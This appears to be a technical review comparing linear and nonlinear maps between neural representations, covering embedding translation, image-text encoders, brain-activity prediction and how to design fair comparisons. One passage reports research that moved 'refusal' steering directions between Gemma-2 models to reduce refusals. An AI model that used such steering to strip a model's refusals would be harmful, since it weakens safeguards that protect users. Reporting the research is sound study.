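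vec2vec's success is therefore not evidence of a nonlinear relation. Its network could have learned something close to Dar's map, so its lower accuracy on pairs such as GTR and E5 probably comes from difficult training. The linear result is also the stronger evidence of shared geometry, because a near-rotation hardly changes the distances between texts, whereas a flexible network can bend one space into another.

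However, finding the right text is much easier than predicting its embedding accurately. After the last step, the mean cosine $c$ between Dar's mapped embeddings and the true ones was between 0.49 and 0.71. If all the embeddings have length 1 and the mapped ones are then multiplied by a constant $s$, the average squared error is $1-2sc+s^2$, which is smallest at $s=c$. R² is then about $c^2$, or between 0.24 and 0.50. The map leaves at least half the variance unexplained but still identifies the right text nearly every time, because the wrong texts are even further away. An unrestricted linear map might explain the rest, or a nonlinear map might be needed. Fitting both to paired embeddings would show which, but neither paper does so.

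The cosines reported for vec2vec are higher, at 0.74 to 0.92, but they include the average embedding, which Dar removes. A large shared average makes even unrelated texts look similar. For translation from GTR to E5, Jha and colleagues report a cosine of 0.83 both for vec2vec and for a baseline that matched almost no texts correctly.

### Image and text encoders

*From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. It matched photographs with captions using seven image encoders and three text encoders with no joint training. Its main score is the share of captions ranked above a photograph's true caption, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

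Finding a map without paired data is much harder here. The unpaired methods vec2vec and mini-vec2vec scored 0.478 and 0.230 (lower is better), while an orthogonal map fitted to 41,391 true pairs scored 0.004. A good linear map therefore exists, and the unpaired methods' failure to find it is not evidence against a linear relation.

Yin and colleagues combine the activations of all the image encoders into one pooled space of 768 dimensions, do the same for the text encoders, and link the two pools with a single orthogonal map. Each encoder also needs its own map into its pool. All the image encoders process the same photographs, so ordinary regression on matched rows can fit these maps. They compare three kinds of encoder-to-pool map on all 21 pairs of encoders with five random seeds, changing nothing else.

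| Map from encoder to pool | Share of captions ranked above the true one |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.0098 |
| Least squares | 0.0079 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units | 0.0079 |

They had predicted that the nonlinear network would reach 0.0065 or better. Instead, it matched least squares to within 0.0002 in all 105 cases. Better results were possible, since using the pooled spaces directly, which requires running every encoder, gave 0.0060.

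This is the cleanest of the comparisons, though it doesn't test a nonlinear map from images to text, because each map's input and output are in the same modality. The pool includes the encoder's own activations, which make up about a seventh of its variance for images and a third for text. A linear map can recover that part easily. The score depends only on rankings, so the nonlinear map could have explained more variance without improving the score.

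Yin and colleagues did get a better score, 0.0068 against 0.0099 for the linear map, with another component they class as nonlinear. This component is a linear layer followed by layer normalization, which rescales the activations for each input separately. But the final comparison uses cosines, which don't depend on the lengths of the vectors, so most of that rescaling cancels out. They also trained the component with a different objective, which is more likely to explain the gain.

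Linear maps do worse on more specialized material. With true pairs, an orthogonal map scored 0.15 on radiology images and their captions and 0.056 on molecules and their descriptions. Nonlinear maps would be more informative on such data than on everyday photographs, where the linear map leaves little error.

### Moving steering directions between language models

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data have linearly related activations. If so, researchers could find a steering direction in a small model, such as one that makes it refuse requests, and use it in a large one.

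Their argument assumes a universal set of features. Let $u(x)$ be the combination of these features active for text $x$, in $D$ dimensions. Each model keeps a linear summary of it:

$$h_S(x)=P_S^{\mathsf T}u(x)+b_S,\qquad h_T(x)=P_T^{\mathsf T}u(x)+b_T.$$

The proposed map is $A=P_T^{\mathsf T}(P_S^{\mathsf T})^{+}$, where $^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. It undoes the source's summary as well as possible, then applies the target's. But the framework also assumes that $D$ is larger than either model's layer, so the source's summary loses information, and an exact linear relation is possible but not guaranteed. For example, if $u$ has three independent parts, and the source keeps the first two while the target keeps the last two, no linear or nonlinear map can predict the third part from the source.

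As evidence, Bello and colleagues took dictionaries of 16,384 features from sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and fitted the smaller model's feature vectors as a linear function of the larger model's. The norm of the error was about 114, which is probably no better than chance. If each feature vector has length 1, as is usual for such dictionaries, the whole target has norm $\sqrt{16384}=128$. The larger model's vectors have 3,584 entries, and a regression on that many unrelated columns would leave an error of about $\sqrt{16384-3584}\approx113$. The two dictionaries were also trained separately, so there is no reason for feature 7 in one to correspond to feature 7 in the other. Random matrices gave much larger errors, but that could be because their entries were larger.

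The steering experiments are more convincing. Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map plus a constant between the two models on ten million tokens of general text, or on a mixture of general text and chat data for the chat versions. They used the difference between average activations on harmless and harmful prompts as the steering direction and mapped it to the other model. According to GPT-4.1's ratings of the answers, the mapped direction reduced refusals about as well as the target model's own, whether it came from the smaller model or the larger one. On most of a set of multiple-choice tasks, mapped directions changed the larger model's answers in much the same way as its own directions did.

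These results complement those of Armstrong and colleagues, who also moved refusal directions with linear maps. Neither team tried a nonlinear map. According to Bello and colleagues, concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder and had mixed or negative results with linear maps. However, Oozeer and colleagues fitted their maps to the same data from which they derived the steering vectors. In the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, adding 32 prompts to the fitting data nearly doubled the effect of a mapped direction. The difference in results may therefore come from the fitting data rather than from nonlinearity.

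Linear maps also have a practical advantage here. If $f(h)=Ah+p$, adding a direction $v$ to the source always changes the prediction by

$$f(h+v)-f(h)=Av,$$

whatever the text. With a nonlinear $f$, this difference depends on $h$, so one steering direction in the source becomes a different direction in the target for every input. (Bello and colleagues' formula for the mapped direction also adds the constant $p$, although $p$ cancels in a difference of two activations.)

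### Predicting brain activity

The clearest reports of nonlinear maps predicting better than linear ones come from neuroscience. In *Mind the Gap*, Han, Cho and colleagues (2025) used the language model LLaMA and the speech model Whisper to predict the brain activity of three people who listened to about 20 hours of podcasts in a scanner. They trained the maps on about 33,000 time points.

The linear map was ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The nonlinear map had one hidden layer of 256 units. It predicted 512 principal components of the brain data, which the researchers then converted back to the roughly 80,000 voxels, or small volumes, that the scanner measures. As a control, they fitted a linear network of the same shape. The table shows the average squared correlation on new stories, in percent.

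| Source | Linear regression, voxels | Linear network, components | Nonlinear network, components | Nonlinear network, voxels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 3.36 |
| Whisper | 2.77 | 2.89 | 3.01 | 2.89 |
| Both | 4.10 | 4.10 | 4.29 | 3.83 |

The paper's headline gain of 17.2% is the difference between linear regression using LLaMA alone (3.66) and the nonlinear network using both LLaMA and Whisper (4.29). About 70% of that gain comes from adding Whisper to the linear regression. With the same inputs, switching from linear regression to the nonlinear network raises the score from 4.10 to 4.29, or less than 5%. When the nonlinear network predicted voxels directly, it did worse than linear regression using either LLaMA alone or both models, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

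The linear control is a good idea because the nonlinear network has fewer weights than the regression. From LLaMA to the 512 components, the regression has 8.4 million weights and the network has 4.3 million, so the network could do better just by overfitting less. But the control lacks the network's dropout and batch normalization, which can both reduce overfitting, so some of the remaining 0.19 points may come from these.

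Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the relation between the language model and the neurons, because the scanner measures blood oxygen, which doesn't respond to neural activity in a strictly linear way. These data also can't show how many nonlinear layers the relation needs, because the network overfitted when Han, Cho and colleagues added hidden layers.

Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, found a larger gain in a small control experiment. The main study tests whether brains and image networks change in corresponding ways between one photograph and another. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two photographs in a third system, such as the image model DINOv2. Linear maps $\Phi_B$ and $\Phi_M$ carry this difference to the brain and to the network, and another linear map $\eta$ leads from the brain to the network. If the two routes agree, then

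$$\Phi_M(\Delta)=\eta(\Phi_B(\Delta)).$$

A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 means chance. Differences in animacy (whether a photograph shows a living thing) agreed best, averaging 0.39.

As a control, Kamitani replaced $\Phi_B$ and $\Phi_M$ with networks that had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. The control used one person's brain data, the image classifier AlexNet and 1,200 training photographs. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations rose by 0.12 to 0.14. In the two combinations of brain region and layer that Kamitani examined closely, the kinds of change still ranked in the same order.

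That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the animacy score changed by up to 0.30 in some combinations, which is large on a scale where chance is 1. The map between the brain and AlexNet also stayed linear throughout, so the gain applies to predictions from the third system. Some of the gain may come from regularization, because the linear maps in the main study use one fixed penalty, and tuning it for each target could have narrowed the gap. Kamitani presents the experiment only as a sanity check and doesn't conclude that nonlinearity is irrelevant.

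Nobody seems to have used nonlinear maps to study the asymmetry that Muzellec and Kar reported, in which models predict neurons better than neurons predict models. Kostousov and colleagues used ridge regression in both directions, with 168 recording sites and 3,200 images. A linear map from 168 sites can only produce predictions that vary in at most 168 dimensions, which is a severe limit when the target layer has far more units. The low score for predicting models from neurons could mean that the recorded neurons lack the information or that they hold it in a nonlinear form. A much higher score with a nonlinear map would support the second explanation, but 3,200 images may be too few to train one.

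### How a gap can arise without a nonlinear relation

Noise in the source can by itself make a nonlinear map predict better than a linear one. Suppose the target is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the source holds the same number plus random noise with variance 1. Without the noise, the source and target would be identical. With the noise, the best linear map has an R² of 0.50, while the best nonlinear prediction, $\tanh(x)$, reaches 0.55. The nonlinear map does better because it uses the fact that the true value is always 1 or −1.

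Noise in the target instead shrinks the gap between the linear and nonlinear scores. If 80% of the target's variance is independent noise, an underlying difference of 0.10 in R² is measured as 0.02. Scores for noisy brain data are therefore hard to compare with scores for networks unless researchers divide each score by the highest score the noise allows.

A penalty that is too strong can make a linear map look inadequate. If ridge regression shrinks every prediction of a perfectly linear relation to 70% of its correct size, R² is $1-0.3^2=0.91$. A nonlinear map with a better-chosen penalty could get close to 1, and the difference would look like evidence of nonlinearity.

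With too little data, the more restricted map usually scores better. Yin and colleagues compared an unrestricted linear map with an orthogonal one on a single pair of encoders. With 100 true image-text pairs, the share of captions ranked too high was 0.024 for the unrestricted map and 0.016 for the orthogonal one. With 1,000 pairs, the orthogonal map improved to 0.0045, but the unrestricted one got slightly worse, at 0.028. The image encoder has 768 units, so 1,000 pairs are barely enough to determine the unrestricted map's weights. Every orthogonal map is also a linear map, so the unrestricted map scored worse only because it is harder to fit. A nonlinear map can score worse than a linear one for the same reason.

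Normalizing the output can turn a linear relation into a nonlinear one. Many embedding models scale every embedding to length 1. Suppose the source is $x$, whose $d$ components are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the target is $x/\lVert x\rVert$. A nonlinear map can predict the target exactly, while the best linear map has an R² of 0.79 when $d=2$, 0.95 when $d=10$ and 0.995 when $d=100$. The gap between the two maps is therefore negligible if the variance is spread over many directions but substantial if a few dominate.

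The gap between linear and nonlinear maps also depends heavily on the range of the inputs, even when the function relating the two systems stays the same. *Do Neural Networks Learn Structure-Preserving Maps?* (Shahzad, 2026) constructs an example in which the target is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, of the source. A linear map still explains 98% of the target's variance because most inputs fall on the nearly straight middle of the curve. If the inputs varied much more widely, the curve would act like a step from one value to another, and for normally distributed inputs the linear R² would fall towards $2/\pi$, or about 0.64.

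The size of the gap also depends on the nonlinear method. Shahzad tried 24 configurations of a neural network, and the best had an error of 0.0197 in preserving the similarities between inputs. Kernel ridge regression, which bases its predictions on similarity to the training examples, had an error of 0.0144.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both maps need the same inputs, targets and held-out data, and researchers should tune them with equal effort. The nonlinear map should also include the linear one as a special case, which researchers can ensure, for example, by adding a nonlinear branch to a linear map. If the branch initially outputs zero and the linear part starts at the least-squares solution, the nonlinear map begins with the linear map's score, which makes training failures easy to spot.

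A linear network with the same shape, dropout and other regularization would separate the effect of nonlinearity from the effect of these choices. If the target has gone through a known final step, such as scaling to length 1, the linear map's output should go through it too. Thobani and colleagues similarly applied softplus to the output of their linear map. Researchers should also fit both maps to increasing amounts of data, because a gap that is still growing at the largest sample is only a lower limit.

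Artificial targets can show how much of a measured gap between the linear and nonlinear maps comes from the fitting procedure. The first target is the linear map's predictions plus its residuals, shuffled across inputs. This target is a linear function of the source plus noise of a realistic size, so any advantage of the nonlinear map on it is an artefact. The second target adds a known nonlinear function of the source that makes up 5% of the target's variance. If the nonlinear map doesn't recover most of that 5%, its failure to beat the linear map on the real target is weak evidence that the relation is linear.
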